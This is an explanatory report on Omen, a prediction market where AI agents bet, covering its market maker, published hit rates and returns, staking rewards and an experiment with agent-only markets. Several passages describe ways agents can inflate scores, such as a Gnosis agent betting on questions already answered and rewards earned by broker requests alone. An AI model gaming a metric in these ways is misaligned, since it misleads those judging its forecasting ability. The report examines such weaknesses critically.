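# Omen as a test of AI forecasting ability: results and criticisms

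## How AI agents forecast and trade on Omen

Omen is a prediction market, a market for betting on future events. It runs on Gnosis Chain, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) whose fees are low enough for programs to make payments of a few cents. AI agents have done most of the betting on Omen since July 2023. Each agent is a program with its own crypto wallet that places bets, usually on the advice of a language model, without a person approving each one. Gnosis, the company behind the blockchain, wrote much of the market's code and runs some of the agents. Olas, a network formerly known as Autonolas, supplies the software and token rewards for most of the others. Every bet stays on the ledger and each question eventually gets an answer, so Omen offers a long public record of forecasts that AI agents made before the events happened.

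The agents trade tokens tied to an outcome. A Yes token pays 1 xDAI, a digital coin worth about one US dollar, if the event happens, and nothing if it does not. A No token does the reverse. Someone who puts the chance at 70% should be willing to buy a Yes token at 0.60 or sell one at 0.80. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, which is why people read a Yes price of 0.70 as a 70% probability. When Gnosis introduced its AI team, it said this reading requires substantial liquidity, meaning money available to bet against, and many rational participants.

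### From human bettors to agents

Accounts of Omen's origin differ slightly. Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* (2025) credits Gnosis with first developing it and DXdao, a collective run by its members' votes, with later managing it. An earlier partnership proposal, *Should Gnosis DAO partner with DXdao and jointly work on Omen*, describes a joint launch, and defiprime names an outside firm, Protofire, as the developer of the first version. In all three accounts, DXdao took on the project. DXdao then lost interest, and Venky (2024), in *Omen 2.0*, says active development ended in 2022. By 2024 Omen belonged to GnosisDAO, through which holders of Gnosis' token vote on Gnosis' affairs. Venky, Leonardo and Diogo (2024), in *GIP-113*, asked GnosisDAO to fund Presagio, a new website for the same contracts. Gnosis' AI developers had already moved to Presagio when the old site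 went down.

The idea of filling the market with agents came from a 2023 conversation between David Minarsch of Olas and Martin Köppelmann of Gnosis. In *The Prediction Agent Economy*, another Olas co-founder says the two agreed that the effort required of human participants had held prediction markets back, and that agents might do the work instead. Forecasting an obscure question takes an evening of reading, and the prize may be a few dollars. Olas (2024) adds that less than 1% of users on platforms such as Polymarket, the largest crypto prediction market, are still active after three months. That figure comes from a promotional case study, but the underlying complaint is old. Gnosis had another motive, and in *Gnosis and Autonolas* it presents the markets as a way to measure the quality of the information that agents collect online.

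### The life of a question

Olas divides the work among four kinds of agent: market creators, traders, prediction brokers and closers.

Valory, Olas' main developer, wrote *Market creator*, software for agents that create markets on Omen. The agent collects news headlines and summaries and asks a language model (GPT-4 by default) to turn them into questions about future events. The default topics are business, science, technology, politics, arts and weather. People approve or reject the proposed questions on a server, so this step is less autonomous than the rest. The agent then picks an approved question at random, opens the market on Omen and provides its initial funds. It withdraws those funds once the closing date is a day or less away. Valory gives no reason for this, but it protects the pool from latecomers who already know the answer and means that most bets are forecasts made at least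 a day ahead.

Trader agents watch for new markets. To get a forecast, a trader normally pays a prediction broker, which Olas also calls a mech, and receives a probability and a confidence score. Brokers differ in the models, data and logic they use, and traders learn over time which ones to prefer. Olas separates the two roles because a trader needs money to bet with and a broker needs access to AI models. This separation makes Omen harder to use as a test of forecasting, because a trader's results depend on its choice of markets, brokers and stakes as well as the broker's forecasting skill. *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (Olas, 2026) lists GPT-4.1, a ranking of brokers' tools and a filter for markets among the past year's upgrades to Olas' own trader, and any of the three could affect the results.

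When the event is over, a closer agent reports the outcome through Realitio, a service where anyone may post an answer with a deposit, or bond, that they lose if the answer is wrong. Others then have time to object (one day, at the market creator's default setting) by posting a different answer with at least double the bond. Kleros, a service that puts disputes to jurors drawn from the public, can arbitrate at the end. Valory's *Market Resolver* (2026), the newest closer, asks a mech for the answer, posts it with a bond of 0.01 xDAI and challenges strangers' answers when they differ from the mech's. Its default limit is 0.04 xDAI, so a rival who posts eight cents can outbid it, and a wrong answer then stands unless somebody else steps in. The final answer determines both who gets paid and which forecasts count as correct.

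Holders then redeem each winning token for 1 xDAI. If the question is invalid, every outcome pays the same amount, as a commenter on the proposal by Venky and colleagues pointed out.

### How the market maker sets the price

A trader buys Yes tokens from an automated market maker, a contract that holds a pool of Yes and No tokens and prices them by formula, so it doesn't need to find someone who wants No tokens. Gnosis' *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets* describes the version on Omen, the constant-product market maker. Whoever funds the pool deposits xDAI, and the contract turns each xDAI into one Yes token and one No token. Exactly one of the two will pay out, so a pair is always worth 1 xDAI.

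Call the number of Yes tokens in the pool Y and the number of No tokens N. The rule is that a purchase must leave the product Y × N unchanged. When a trader spends an amount b on Yes, three things happen:

1. The contract turns b into b new Yes tokens and b new No tokens and adds them to the pool.
2. The product is now too large.
3. The contract hands Yes tokens to the trader until the product is back at its old value.

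The trader receives Y + b − YN/(N + b) Yes tokens. For a very small b, this is about b × (Y + N)/N, so one Yes token costs about N/(Y + N). People read this price as the probability of Yes. The scarcer token in the pool costs more.

In a pool with 10 Yes and 10 No tokens, the product is 100 and the Yes price is 10/20, or 0.50. If a trader bets 2 on Yes, the pool grows to 12 of each. To bring the product back to 100, it keeps 100/12 = 8.33 Yes tokens and the trader receives the other 3.67. The new price is 12/(8.33 + 12), or 0.59. At a fixed price of 0.50, the same money would have bought 4 tokens. The trader has paid an average of 0.545 per token, so the bet makes sense only if the true chance is above 54.5%. In *Napkin math for Binary Prediction Markets*, gabrielfior derives simpler payoff formulas that ignore this price change, but they hold only for bets much smaller than the pool. In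 Gnosis' own example, a bet of 10 in the same pool buys 15 tokens and raises the price to 0.80.

There is also a fee, 2% by default in Valory's market creator, which goes to the liquidity provider who funded the pool. If the contract takes the fee out of the stake, the bet of 2 buys 3.60 tokens instead of 3.67. The default funding is 0.01 xDAI, or one cent. A bettor's profit in a fresh pool can't exceed the amount the funder put in, so a bet of 2 would win at most one cent, and the default can't be a guide to the pools agents really trade in. Operators set both the fee and the funding themselves, and the usual size of a live pool can only be found from the ledger. Pool size matters a good deal for reading prices, because one agent's bet of 2 moves the "probability" by nine points in a pool of 10 but would hardly move it in a pool of 1,000.

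### Gnosis' own agents

Gnosis also builds its own traders, outside the Olas system of brokers. It counts more than 60 designs, and not all of them try to forecast. One flips a coin, which *Simple Agents* recommends as a baseline for judging the others. *Specialized Agents* includes one that looks for pairs of questions with linked answers and bets on both to lock in a profit, one that bets against the way the market leans, and one that copies questions from other platforms to Omen. An accuracy figure for all the wallets on Omen would mix such bets with real forecasts.

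The most ambitious design is the General Agent, which can check its balance, place bets, collect winnings and rewrite its own instructions. Gnosis' *Introducing the General Agent* describes two starting prompts, one telling the agent to be a trader and one telling it only to learn, survive and evolve. Even with the vaguer prompt, it placed a bet within ten steps. Each run cost about $0.25 in fees to model providers. The developers chose to disregard these fees in their discussion, although they are large relative to a bet of a dollar or two.

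The Prophet agents are more typical and rely on Agentcoin's *Prediction Prophet*, an open-source research program. It uses a language model to generate search queries from a question, then runs the most relevant ones through a web search service. It downloads the pages, splits the text into short chunks and compiles those closest in meaning to each query into a report. A model then makes a prediction from the report. Gnosis has run versions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. A different design, in *Research Agents*, also looks up similar markets, gathers evidence on both sides and adjusts its confidence to the quality of the evidence.

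After estimating a probability, the agent decides how much to bet. The Prophet version on OpenAI's GPT-4o uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to stake so that it grows as fast as possible over many bets. For an estimated probability p and a fixed price q, the share is (p − q)/(1 − q). An agent that estimates a probability of 0.70 when the price is 0.50 should stake 40% of its money, or 2 xDAI out of 5. But the agent's own purchase raises the price, which lowers the best stake. In the pool of 10 from the example above, it drops to about 1.46 xDAI, ignoring the fee. Gnosis' developers extended the formula to account for this, and they also keep each of this agent's bets between 1 and 5 dollars.

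An overconfident agent that uses Kelly betting can lose heavily even when it bets on the right side. Suppose the price is 0.50, the true chance is 0.60 and the agent believes the chance is 0.90. It will win more often than it loses, but it will stake 80% of its money every time. Over a long run of such bets, it will almost certainly go broke unless its stakes are capped.

### Three ways to score a forecast

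The hit rate, which Olas calls prediction accuracy or success rate, is the share of bets placed on the outcome that occurred. It doesn't measure how confident the agent was.

The Brier score is the average, across all questions, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The logarithmic score is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. A forecaster who says 0.50 every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

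Suppose two forecasters answer the same five questions. Both lean Yes on all five, and four of the events happen.

| | Forecast on each question | Hit rate | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.80 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Forecaster B | 0.99 | 80% | 0.196 | 0.93 |

A and B have the same hit rate. A has the better Brier score because A was no more confident than the results justified. The logarithmic score penalizes B's one confident miss more heavily than the Brier score does, and ranks B below a forecaster who answers 0.50 to every question.

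A high hit rate also doesn't imply a profit, so hit rates mean little without the prices paid. For example, an agent that wins 80% of its bets but pays 0.85 for each token loses about 6% of what it stakes, before fees.

Anyone can work out hit rates from the ledger, because it records both bets and outcomes. Brier and logarithmic scores also require the probability behind each bet, which can't be determined from the bet alone. Venky listed Brier scores for agents among the features planned for later versions of Presagio. A few months later, in the discussion of the funding proposal, a Gnosis developer described a new contract to which agents would upload their estimated probabilities and reasoning.

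## What the public records show about accuracy and profit

The ledger records the agents' bets but not the probabilities behind them, so the accuracy figures that Gnosis and Olas publish are hit rates. In July 2024 Gnosis put the accuracy of its best agents at around 65%. Olas reported 79% in its case study that November. At the end of 2025, Olas (2025) reported that selected traders had reached about 74%. The latest dated figure is 68%, from Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026), which announced a page of daily statistics on the Omenstrat agents.

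| Date | Publisher | Hit rate | Agents covered | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Gnosis | about 65% | Gnosis' top performers | not stated |
| November 2024 | Olas | 79% | not stated | not stated |
| December 2025 | Olas | up to about 74% | selected traders | last quarter of 2025 |
| June 2026 | Olas | 68% | Omenstrat agents | 30 days |

The four figures cover different agents, so their apparent rise and slow decline don't form a trend. Two describe hand-picked agents, while the June 2026 figure is an average for Omenstrat as a whole. Olas gave no sample, period or method for the 79% figure. It began tracking accuracy daily only in late 2025, so no continuous series goes back far enough to check that figure. In the year to January 2026, Olas also gave its trader a newer model and a filter for markets, and the questions change with the news.

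Selecting the highest-scoring agents raises the hit rate even if all the agents are equally good. Suppose 375 agents (the daily average in the month to mid-June 2026) each have a true hit rate of 68% and each bet on 100 separate questions. The top agent would probably score a little over 80% by luck alone. With 1,000 questions each, it would still score about 72%. A best score of 74% therefore requires little or no extra skill.

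Some of Gnosis' agents can also score well without forecasting anything. *Simple Agents* describes a Known Outcome Agent that uses GPT-4 to find questions whose answers are already known and bets on them unless the price is above 95%. If an agent like this was among the top performers, the 65% includes bets on outcomes that were already known. For details of the figure, Gnosis referred readers to its dashboard on Dune, a website for charting blockchain data. That dashboard also tracks agents from Olas and Agentcoin, and Gnosis' *prediction-market-agent*, the public code for its traders, links to a Dune dashboard too. But regular written results haven't followed, and Gnosis' July 2025 overview reports how active the Olas agents were without giving their accuracy or returns.

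### How Olas counts a correct prediction

Olas' *Data verification* lists the database queries behind its statistics. To get the success rate, Olas takes the latest 10,000 bets in closed markets, leaves out markets with invalid outcomes, and calculates the share of bets on the right side. The query retrieves only the side of each bet and the market's answer, so the success rate doesn't account for the size of a bet or the price paid.

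Olas describes these markets as resolved, but the query only checks that a market has a current answer. On Realitio, such an answer may still be open to challenge, though this would matter only if challenges often succeed.

The 10,000-bet window is fairly short, equal to about 27 bets for each agent active on a typical day at June 2026 activity levels. The 68% accuracy figure in the Explorer announcement covers 30 days instead, so two current accuracy figures from Olas may not describe the same bets.

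If all 10,000 bets in the sample were independent, the margin of error on a rate of 68% would be about 0.9 percentage points either way. The actual margin is wider because many agents bet on the same question and can buy their estimates from the same brokers. When they all get a question wrong, the sample counts one mistake many times.

Olas doesn't report how many separate questions its Omen figure covers. For Polystrat, a similar agent that trades on Polymarket, Olas (2026) counted nearly 14,700 trades in 1,750 markets, or about eight per market. If Omen had the same ratio and all the agents in a market took the same side, the 10,000 bets would be equivalent to about 1,200 independent forecasts, and the margin of error would be between two and three percentage points. The margin would be wider if the bets were spread over fewer markets.

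The agents also choose which questions to answer. According to Olas' *Omenstrat*, the agent trades in the markets where its confidence is highest. That is sensible for a trader, but a forecaster who can skip hard questions should have a higher success rate than one who has to answer everything, because the success rate doesn't penalize skipping.

### Why a hit rate doesn't reveal the profit

Suppose an agent stakes 1 xDAI on each of 100 questions and wins 68 of the bets. If it pays 0.60 xDAI per token, each stake buys 1.67 tokens, and the 68 winning bets pay out 113 xDAI, a profit of 13%. If it pays 0.75 xDAI per token, each stake buys 1.33 tokens, the same 68 bets pay out 91 xDAI, and the agent loses 9%.

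If the agent stakes the same amount on every bet and always buys at price q, a hit rate of h gives a return of h/q − 1. The agent breaks even when the price equals its hit rate, here 0.68. A 2% market fee lowers the break-even price to about 0.67, and payments to brokers lower it further.

An agent can raise its hit rate by betting on favorites. If the market correctly prices outcomes at 0.90, an agent that buys them will win 90% of the time and, before fees, break even on average. Olas' market filter could therefore have changed the hit rate without changing the quality of the forecasts. Agents that moved from expensive favorites to underpriced long shots would win less often but make more money, so a fall in the hit rate from 79% to 68% wouldn't prove that they had become worse at trading.

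In *Pearl prediction markets and the long tail of AI liquidity*, a crypto.news interview from March 2026, Olas co-founder David Minarsch said that the company's Polystrat agents were right 56 to 69% of the time on Polymarket but were "not yet at a fleet-wide break even". He added that individual agents had returned up to 100%, and that the agents had done two to three times as well as human traders, though the interview doesn't specify the measure.

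The top of Polystrat's accuracy range is close to Omenstrat's 68%, and Polystrat's losses show that being right about two times in three isn't enough to assume a profit. The Omen agents don't necessarily lose money as well, since they face different questions, prices and opponents.

### Olas' two measures of return

Olas' total ROI adds betting profits to staking rewards and subtracts costs, which include the bets themselves, gas (the blockchain's transaction fees) and payments to brokers. Partial ROI counts only profit from the prediction markets. Olas leaves requests to brokers about open markets out of the calculation because the resulting bets haven't paid out yet.

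An agent's total ROI can be positive while its partial ROI is negative. Suppose a hypothetical agent spends 100 xDAI on bets and 5 on gas and broker fees, then collects 95 in winnings and OLAS tokens worth 15. Its total ROI is 5/105, or about +5%. Without the token rewards, it has lost 10 on an outlay of 105, so its partial ROI is about −10%. (This assumes that partial ROI also subtracts gas and broker fees, which Olas' short definition leaves unclear.) If the price of OLAS then halves, total ROI falls to about −2%, even though the agent's forecasts are as good as before.

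Olas calculates ROI from cumulative totals of bets, payouts, fees and rewards, but its success rate covers only the latest 10,000 bets. The ROI therefore includes the results of older agents with older models, so readers can't attribute it to the recent success rate alone. Olas converts the rewards into dollars without stating which day's token price it uses. If it uses the current price, every change in that price alters the reported value of rewards that operators received long ago. Its listed costs exclude the OLAS that operators must lock up to qualify for rewards.

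There are no dated values of partial and total ROI for the whole Omen fleet. Olas' 2024 case study, late-2025 round-up and Explorer announcement all lack them. Olas' live page for the Omen economy gives headline figures for average total ROI, the yield on staked OLAS and accuracy, but not for partial ROI. This is a serious gap, because partial ROI would show whether the agents made money from their bets.

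The closest thing to a dated return is for a single agent, number 2268, which Olas singled out in the round-up of late 2025 for an "85% MTD aggregate ROI" (MTD means month to date). Olas didn't say whether this includes staking rewards. To make 85% from betting alone, an agent that wins 74% of equal bets would have to pay an average of about 0.40 per token. Mispricing that large would be remarkable. Token rewards or a few lucky long shots could produce the same return, and either seems at least as likely for an agent that Olas picked out for its good month.

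A single agent's profit is also easy to fake. Olas' *Coding Clairvoyance*, an early contest for trading agents, covered 900 Omen markets with 10 xDAI of initial funding each. Its rules allowed Kleros to exclude entrants for manipulation, such as using a second account to lose money to their own agent on purpose. Nothing suggests that agent 2268 benefited from such trades, but they cost little in markets this small, so a ranking by profit needs some check against them.

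Olas' own account of its incentives also gives a reason to doubt that betting alone was profitable in the early days. In *The Prediction Agent Economy*, an Olas co-founder wrote in 2024 that rewards are especially useful "before the agents have matured to be reliably profitable" and acknowledged that the system wasn't perfectly accurate yet.

Partial ROI would still be an imperfect measure of forecasting skill. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for forecasting agents, notes that trading profit also depends on timing, bet size and the trader's appetite for risk.

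### Valory's dashboards

An average for hundreds of agents may hide a few large winners among many losers. Valory's *Traders monitoring dashboard* has charts that would show this. For each week, Valory plots the lowest, highest, median and mean result across traders, along with the range of the middle half. It does the same for the percentage of winning trades. Valory also sorts the traders into three groups:

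- Olas traders buy estimates from brokers and have an entry in Olas' registry.
- Non-Olas traders buy estimates but have no entry in the registry.
- Unclassified traders don't buy estimates from Olas' brokers.

Comparing the unclassified wallets with the others is only a rough test of whether the brokers' estimates are worth buying. A Gnosis agent that does its own research, a trader that bets at random and a person betting by hand would all be unclassified. The groups may also choose different markets and stake different amounts, and any of these differences could explain a gap between their results.

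Another chart shows the error of market prices as forecasts. Valory calculates the logarithmic score of the price for each closed market. A price of 0.95 on the true outcome gives an error of 0.05, a price of 0.75 gives 0.29, and a price of 0.10 gives 2.30. A constant forecast of 0.50 would score 0.69, so a typical error above that would mean that the prices were less accurate than that forecast.

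Valory caps the error at 20 for markets that ended up completely on the wrong side. One such market can badly distort the mean. If 99 markets have an error of 0.10 and one has an error of 20, the mean is about 0.30, while the median is still 0.10. The median is the better guide to an ordinary market, though the mean reflects the one very large error.

The error also depends on when Valory reads the price, which its description of the chart doesn't specify. Once the market creator has withdrawn its funds, a tiny bet can move the price a long way, so a very late reading could reflect the last bet more than the market's forecast. Even so, this error is the closest thing to a score for probabilities in Omen's public statistics, and it would be more informative than another hit rate.

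Valory explains the charts without stating any results, so its descriptions contain no dated numbers to compare with Olas' announcements. The charts haven't always been available. In November 2025, Valory's *trader_agents_performance* page, which hosts the traders dashboard, displayed a runtime error. Valory's companion project, *olas-prediction-live-dashboard*, contains notebooks for analyzing returns, invalid markets and the accuracy of brokers' tools. Valory has evidently studied these questions in some detail, which makes the lack of a written summary more frustrating.

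### What a simple strategy would score

A hit rate of 68% is impressive only if a much simpler strategy would score much lower. Gnosis' coin flipper, the worked example in Gnosis Labs' *Creating a new trader agent*, should be right half the time on questions with two possible answers, however hard they are. Beating it shows only that an agent's picks aren't random, which is a weak test for a program that can read the news.

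*Simple Agents* gives the coin flipper's expected ROI as about 0%. This figure was not measured, and it is probably too high. In the earlier example of a pool with 10 tokens on each side, a bet of 2 xDAI buys 3.60 tokens after the fee. If the starting price of 0.50 is correct, those tokens pay out half the time, so the agent gets back 1.80 xDAI on average and loses 10%, mostly because its own bet raises the price. Even an agent with some skill could lose money in the same pool.

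Betting No on every question is a tougher baseline. Market creators turn headlines into questions about whether something will happen by a certain date, and often it doesn't. If 68% of Omen's questions ended in No, a program that always bet No would have matched Omenstrat's accuracy in June 2026. None of the announcements gives the share of markets that ended in No. Olas could easily add it, since its accuracy query already retrieves each market's answer.

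The most useful baseline is the market price just before each of an agent's bets. A researcher could compare how often the agent was right with how often the side priced above 0.50 was right. If the two rates are equal, the agent's choice of side added nothing to what the price already implied. The ledger contains the trades needed to reconstruct these prices. The researcher would have to leave out bets made at exactly 0.50, where neither side is the favorite. These may be common because a new market with equal numbers of Yes and No tokens starts at that price.

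The same trades would also show whether the agents won often enough to profit at the prices they paid. If an agent bought one token per bet, its profit per token before other costs would equal its hit rate minus the average price. With a hit rate of 68%, it would make 0.08 xDAI per token at an average price of 0.60 xDAI and lose 0.02 xDAI at an average price of 0.70 xDAI.

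## How subsidies, rewards and agent-only trading affect the results

Whether Omen's agents can make money depends on who takes the other side of their bets. Typically, this is a pool that somebody funded without expecting a profit. The other bettors are mostly agents too, and many of them collect token rewards for staying active. These conditions affect how much can be learned about forecasting ability from profits, prices and trading activity on Omen.

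### Who pays the winners

According to *Omen 2.0*, every market that AI agents created in 2024 came with a budget for its pool, and GnosisDAO managed this liquidity. A commercial market maker hopes to earn more in fees than it loses to better-informed traders, but *The Prediction Agent Economy* describes Omen's market creators as having no real profit motive and being "more or less hardcoded" to turn current events into markets. Its author did expect market making to become profitable in the long run.

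The pricing rule limits how much traders can win from a pool. Suppose a funder puts in 10 xDAI, which creates 10 Yes and 10 No tokens and a Yes price of 0.50. Traders then buy Yes until the price reaches 0.90. The pool now holds 3.33 Yes and 30 No tokens, and the traders have paid 20 xDAI for 26.67 Yes tokens. If Yes occurs, they collect 26.67 xDAI, a gain of 6.67. The funder is left with 3.33 Yes tokens worth 3.33 xDAI, a loss of 6.67. If No occurs, the traders lose 20 xDAI and the funder gains 20.

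For a pool that opens at 0.50 with funding F and ends at a Yes price of p, the traders' combined gain when Yes occurs is F × (1 − √((1 − p)/p)), before fees. The number of agents and the price's path to p don't affect this total. The gain approaches F as p approaches 1 but never exceeds it, so traders as a group can't win more from a market than its funders put in. One agent can win more, but only if other traders lose. If 20 agents bet in a pool of 10 xDAI, their average profit can't exceed 0.50 xDAI, even before they pay fees and brokers.

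The funder should expect to lose money if the traders are skilled. When the final price matches the true chance, the average loss is F × (1 − 2√(p(1 − p))), or 4 xDAI in the example above. With a 2% fee, traders would have to bet 200 xDAI in this pool to cover that loss, ten times what it took to move the price. The Presagio team ran into the same problem. In the discussion of their funding proposal, Venky and colleagues wrote that they had learned from the original Omen how much volume a market needs before providing liquidity is profitable.

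Any profit the agents made as a group would therefore have to come from the funders or from people who bet against the agents. Making that profit also wouldn't take much skill, because the opening price of 0.50 is a default set without studying the question. If 68% of Omen's questions ended in No, a program could make an average of 0.67 xDAI per 10 xDAI pool, before fees, by buying No in every new pool until the price of No reached 0.68, without reading the questions.

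Subsidies are a normal way to pay for information. Without one, traders can profit only from one another, and a well-informed trader has little reason to bet if everyone else is equally careful. Economists use subsidized markets in the laboratory for this reason. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had language models trade with a market maker that loses about £69 if the price starts at 0.50 and ends at the right answer. Omen's funders likewise pay the most when traders push the price toward the truth, so the subsidy rewards accuracy. However, interpreting the agents' profit requires comparing it with what a simple rule would have earned from the same pools.

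Small pools also discourage skilled traders. A professional who knew the answer for certain could win only a few dollars from a pool of 10 xDAI, so a wrong price may persist because correcting it isn't worth anyone's time. An agent that earns a high return on stakes of one or two dollars couldn't earn the same return on stakes of a thousand, because its own purchases would move the price against it.

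### Agents betting against agents

An agent can profit by being slightly less wrong than the other agents, so profit is a weak test of forecasting ability when the agents run similar software and buy their forecasts from the same brokers. Because traders learn to favor the brokers that have done best, they should come to rely on the same few over time.

Agreement among traders is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. *The Prediction Agent Economy* suggests that 90% of traders saying Yes is a strong signal that the event will happen, which would be true if the traders had reached their views separately. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With 100 traders and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Nobody has published the correlation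 for Omen's agents, but traders who buy the same estimate from the same broker make the same error, so their agreement adds no information.

Shared brokers may also affect the scoring. Closers pay brokers to find out what happened, so similar models may supply both the forecast and the answer used to grade it. If the models misread an ambiguous question the same way, and nobody challenges the result, the ledger will show the forecast as correct.

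Copied markets also let agents profit from other people's forecasts. One of Gnosis' agents copies questions to Omen from other platforms, where a price may already exist, and another Gnosis design looks up similar markets as part of its research. Suppose an event is priced at 85% on the original market and the Omen copy opens at 50%. If 85% is right, an agent that buys until the prices match will make an average of 2.86 xDAI from a pool of 10, before fees. This is sensible trading, and a person would do the same, but the bettors on the other platform did the forecasting. The published accuracy figures don't separate copied questions from new ones.

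Hit rates and Brier scores are more reliable here than profits, because they compare forecasts with events and don't depend on how good the other traders are. People can also bet on Omen and correct the agents' errors, but the potential winnings are so small that few may bother.

### An experiment with agent-only markets

Prices can be more accurate than any one trader if each trader knows something different and the others can infer it from the trades. Galanis, an economist at Durham University, tested whether this happens when the traders are language models. He ran 4,076 markets with three AI traders each. Every trader started with £1,000 and some private information, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million. Together, the three traders always had enough information to answer the market's question. They took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds and could see earlier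 trades.

In the easiest version, the answer is Yes if at least two of three facts are true, and each trader knows whether one of them is. All three are true. The first trader should put the chance of Yes at 75% and move the price there. The second can work out from this price that the first trader's fact is true, combine that with its own, and push the price to 1.

The hardest version is a form of a well-known logic puzzle. Each trader knows two of the three facts, and the answer is Yes only if exactly two are true. Again all three are true, so the right answer is No. The first two traders can't tell, so the price should stay at 0.50. The third must reason that if the fact it can't see were false, the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price. Since the second trader didn't move it, the fact must be true.

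In January 2026, eight models traded in twelve teams. The median price of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the hard version and 0.50 in the hardest. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then their developers' strongest models. The table shows the share of markets whose final price was within 0.10 of the right answer.

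| Version | Rule for Yes | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts true | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | all three true, but one trader knows its fact is false | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | all three true, and they are | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | exactly two true, and each trader knows two facts | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, better models made fewer confident mistakes but did not find the answer more often. Prices ended within 0.10 of the wrong answer in 30.3% of markets for all the January teams and 10.4% for the April teams. Two-thirds of the April markets ended near 0.50. A price near 0.50 is safer for the traders, but someone reading it would learn nothing about the answer.

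Traders in the first 1,772 markets lost an average of £46 each, whereas perfect reasoning would have earned them £25. Their combined profit depends only on the opening price, the final price and the outcome, as it does on Omen before fees. The average loss therefore means that trading moved prices further from the truth, as measured by the logarithmic score. Most of the loss came from a small number of markets where prices implied near certainty in the wrong answer, while the typical market's price ended close to the truth.

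The experiment also gives direct evidence that a trader's profit depends on its opponents. Galanis measured each model's ability with a general index on which his January models scored between 7 and 46. A trader earned about £14 more for each additional point of its own score, but about £11 less for each additional point of its market's average score. By these estimates, an agent would earn roughly £73 less if its two rivals each scored ten points higher. Only Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest score of the eight models, made money overall.

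Prices didn't improve when agents traded for longer, could post public comments or were told what had happened in earlier markets. People also struggle with this kind of reasoning, rarely managing more than two steps of it in comparable experiments, so the results don't show that agents are worse at it than human traders.

The results of Galanis's experiment apply only partly to Omen. Galanis gave each trader a different piece of the answer, while Omen's agents mostly search the same web and may have little private information to pool. An Omen price can be accurate because one good broker got the question right. The experiment undermines the idea that a crowd of agents will produce a better price just by trading with one another, at least when the answer depends on working out what the others know.

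### What earns a staking reward

Olas pays many of the operators to keep their agents active. Moscatiello, Minarsch and colleagues describe the rule for traders in *Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent*. The operator registers an agent and locks up a deposit in a staking contract. The contract checks at intervals whether the number of requests the agent has sent to prediction brokers has risen by a set amount. If it has, the agent earns OLAS tokens.

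This check does not measure accuracy. Moscatiello and colleagues write that the contract pays out according to "trader performance", but the only performance they specify is the number of requests. On this description, an agent that bought the required estimates would qualify even if it bet against all of them or placed no bets. The quota can differ between contracts, and nobody can change it once a contract is live.

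The reward budget doesn't depend on accuracy either. Holders of locked OLAS vote on how to divide new tokens among staking programs. The total for each period can't exceed the smallest of three amounts: the votes cast, the tokens available for staking, and the number of places for agents multiplied by the maximum reward per place.

Olas could reward accuracy. According to its current guide, *Get agents reliably doing work for your organization*, anyone can write a staking contract with their own performance targets, and Omen's bets and outcomes are already on the ledger. But a target based on the share of bets won would encourage agents to bet on favorites, so the target would also need to account for prices.

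Under the present rule, operators still have a reason to want good forecasts. Suppose the reward is worth 1 xDAI a day, and an agent loses 0.30 xDAI on its bets and spends 0.20 on brokers and transaction fees. Its operator is 0.50 ahead and has no reason to stop, but would be 0.80 ahead with a better agent that broke even on its bets. The reward does remove the pressure on losing agents to leave, which in an ordinary market helps to improve prices over time. Because each agent earns its own reward, an operator may also do better with five copies of a mediocre agent than with one good one, provided there are enough places and enough OLAS to lock up.

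The best defense of the scheme is that the rewards are meant to be temporary, supporting agents until they can profit from betting. Moscatiello and colleagues expect newly issued tokens to pay for the early stage, and income from services that Olas owns to replace them gradually. This is a reasonable way to start a market that nobody would otherwise join. By June 2026, however, the agents had been trading for almost three years, and Olas had published no dated partial ROI for the fleet to show whether they could manage without the rewards. Olas's statistics page lists protocol fees as 0%, so that source of income was contributing nothing. The clearest test would be to stop the rewards for a few months and see how many agents kept trading.

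### What the activity figures count

Olas reported 14.3 million transactions by its Omen agents between July 2023 and mid-June 2026. The total was just over 300,000 when *The Prediction Agent Economy* appeared in 2024. About 521,000 of the transactions took place in the final 30 days, when an average of 375 agents were active each day, or about 46 transactions per agent per day.

Few of these 14.3 million transactions are separate forecasts. An agent that pays for an estimate, places a bet and later redeems its winnings may make three transactions for one prediction. An agent that asks about ten markets before betting on one makes many more. Olas's breakdown of its prediction economy's transactions also includes brokers, market creators and closers. The announcement mentions only what traders do, so it isn't clear whether the total includes the others.

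Requests to brokers also earn the staking reward, so a more generous reward would raise the transaction count even if interest in the forecasts had not changed. The program openly aims to increase activity. Olas' *AI Agents Collaborate & Compete* describes the goal of its prediction economy as encouraging agents to take part in specific markets, and Moscatiello and colleagues promote staking to other blockchains as a way to gain daily active users. Although the transaction count is good evidence that Olas met this aim, it doesn't reliably indicate demand for predictions.

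Olas counts a wallet as an active agent on any day it makes at least one transaction. One person can run many wallets. Olas also counts operators, but only as a total across all its networks and services, so the 375 wallets on Omen could belong to 375 people or to a few dozen. Wallets run by the same operator probably share settings and brokers, which makes their forecasts even less independent.

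The effect of reward-seeking on the hit rate is less clear. An operator who wants only the tokens may run Olas' standard trader and be as accurate as anyone else using it. A careless operator might place tiny bets at random, which would lower the average because they count as much as serious bets. The rewards therefore make the activity figures much weaker evidence, but they don't show that the 68% hit rate is too high.

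### The dispute over funding Omen 2.0

In GIP-113, a disputed September 2024 proposal, Venky and colleagues asked GnosisDAO for $400,000 and 600 GNO, Gnosis' own token, to develop the Presagio website over 14 months. They also asked for control of the omen.eth web name. The grant would pay for the site and its marketing, but not for the pools or the agents. One measure of success was an increase of at least 500% in transactions using Omen.

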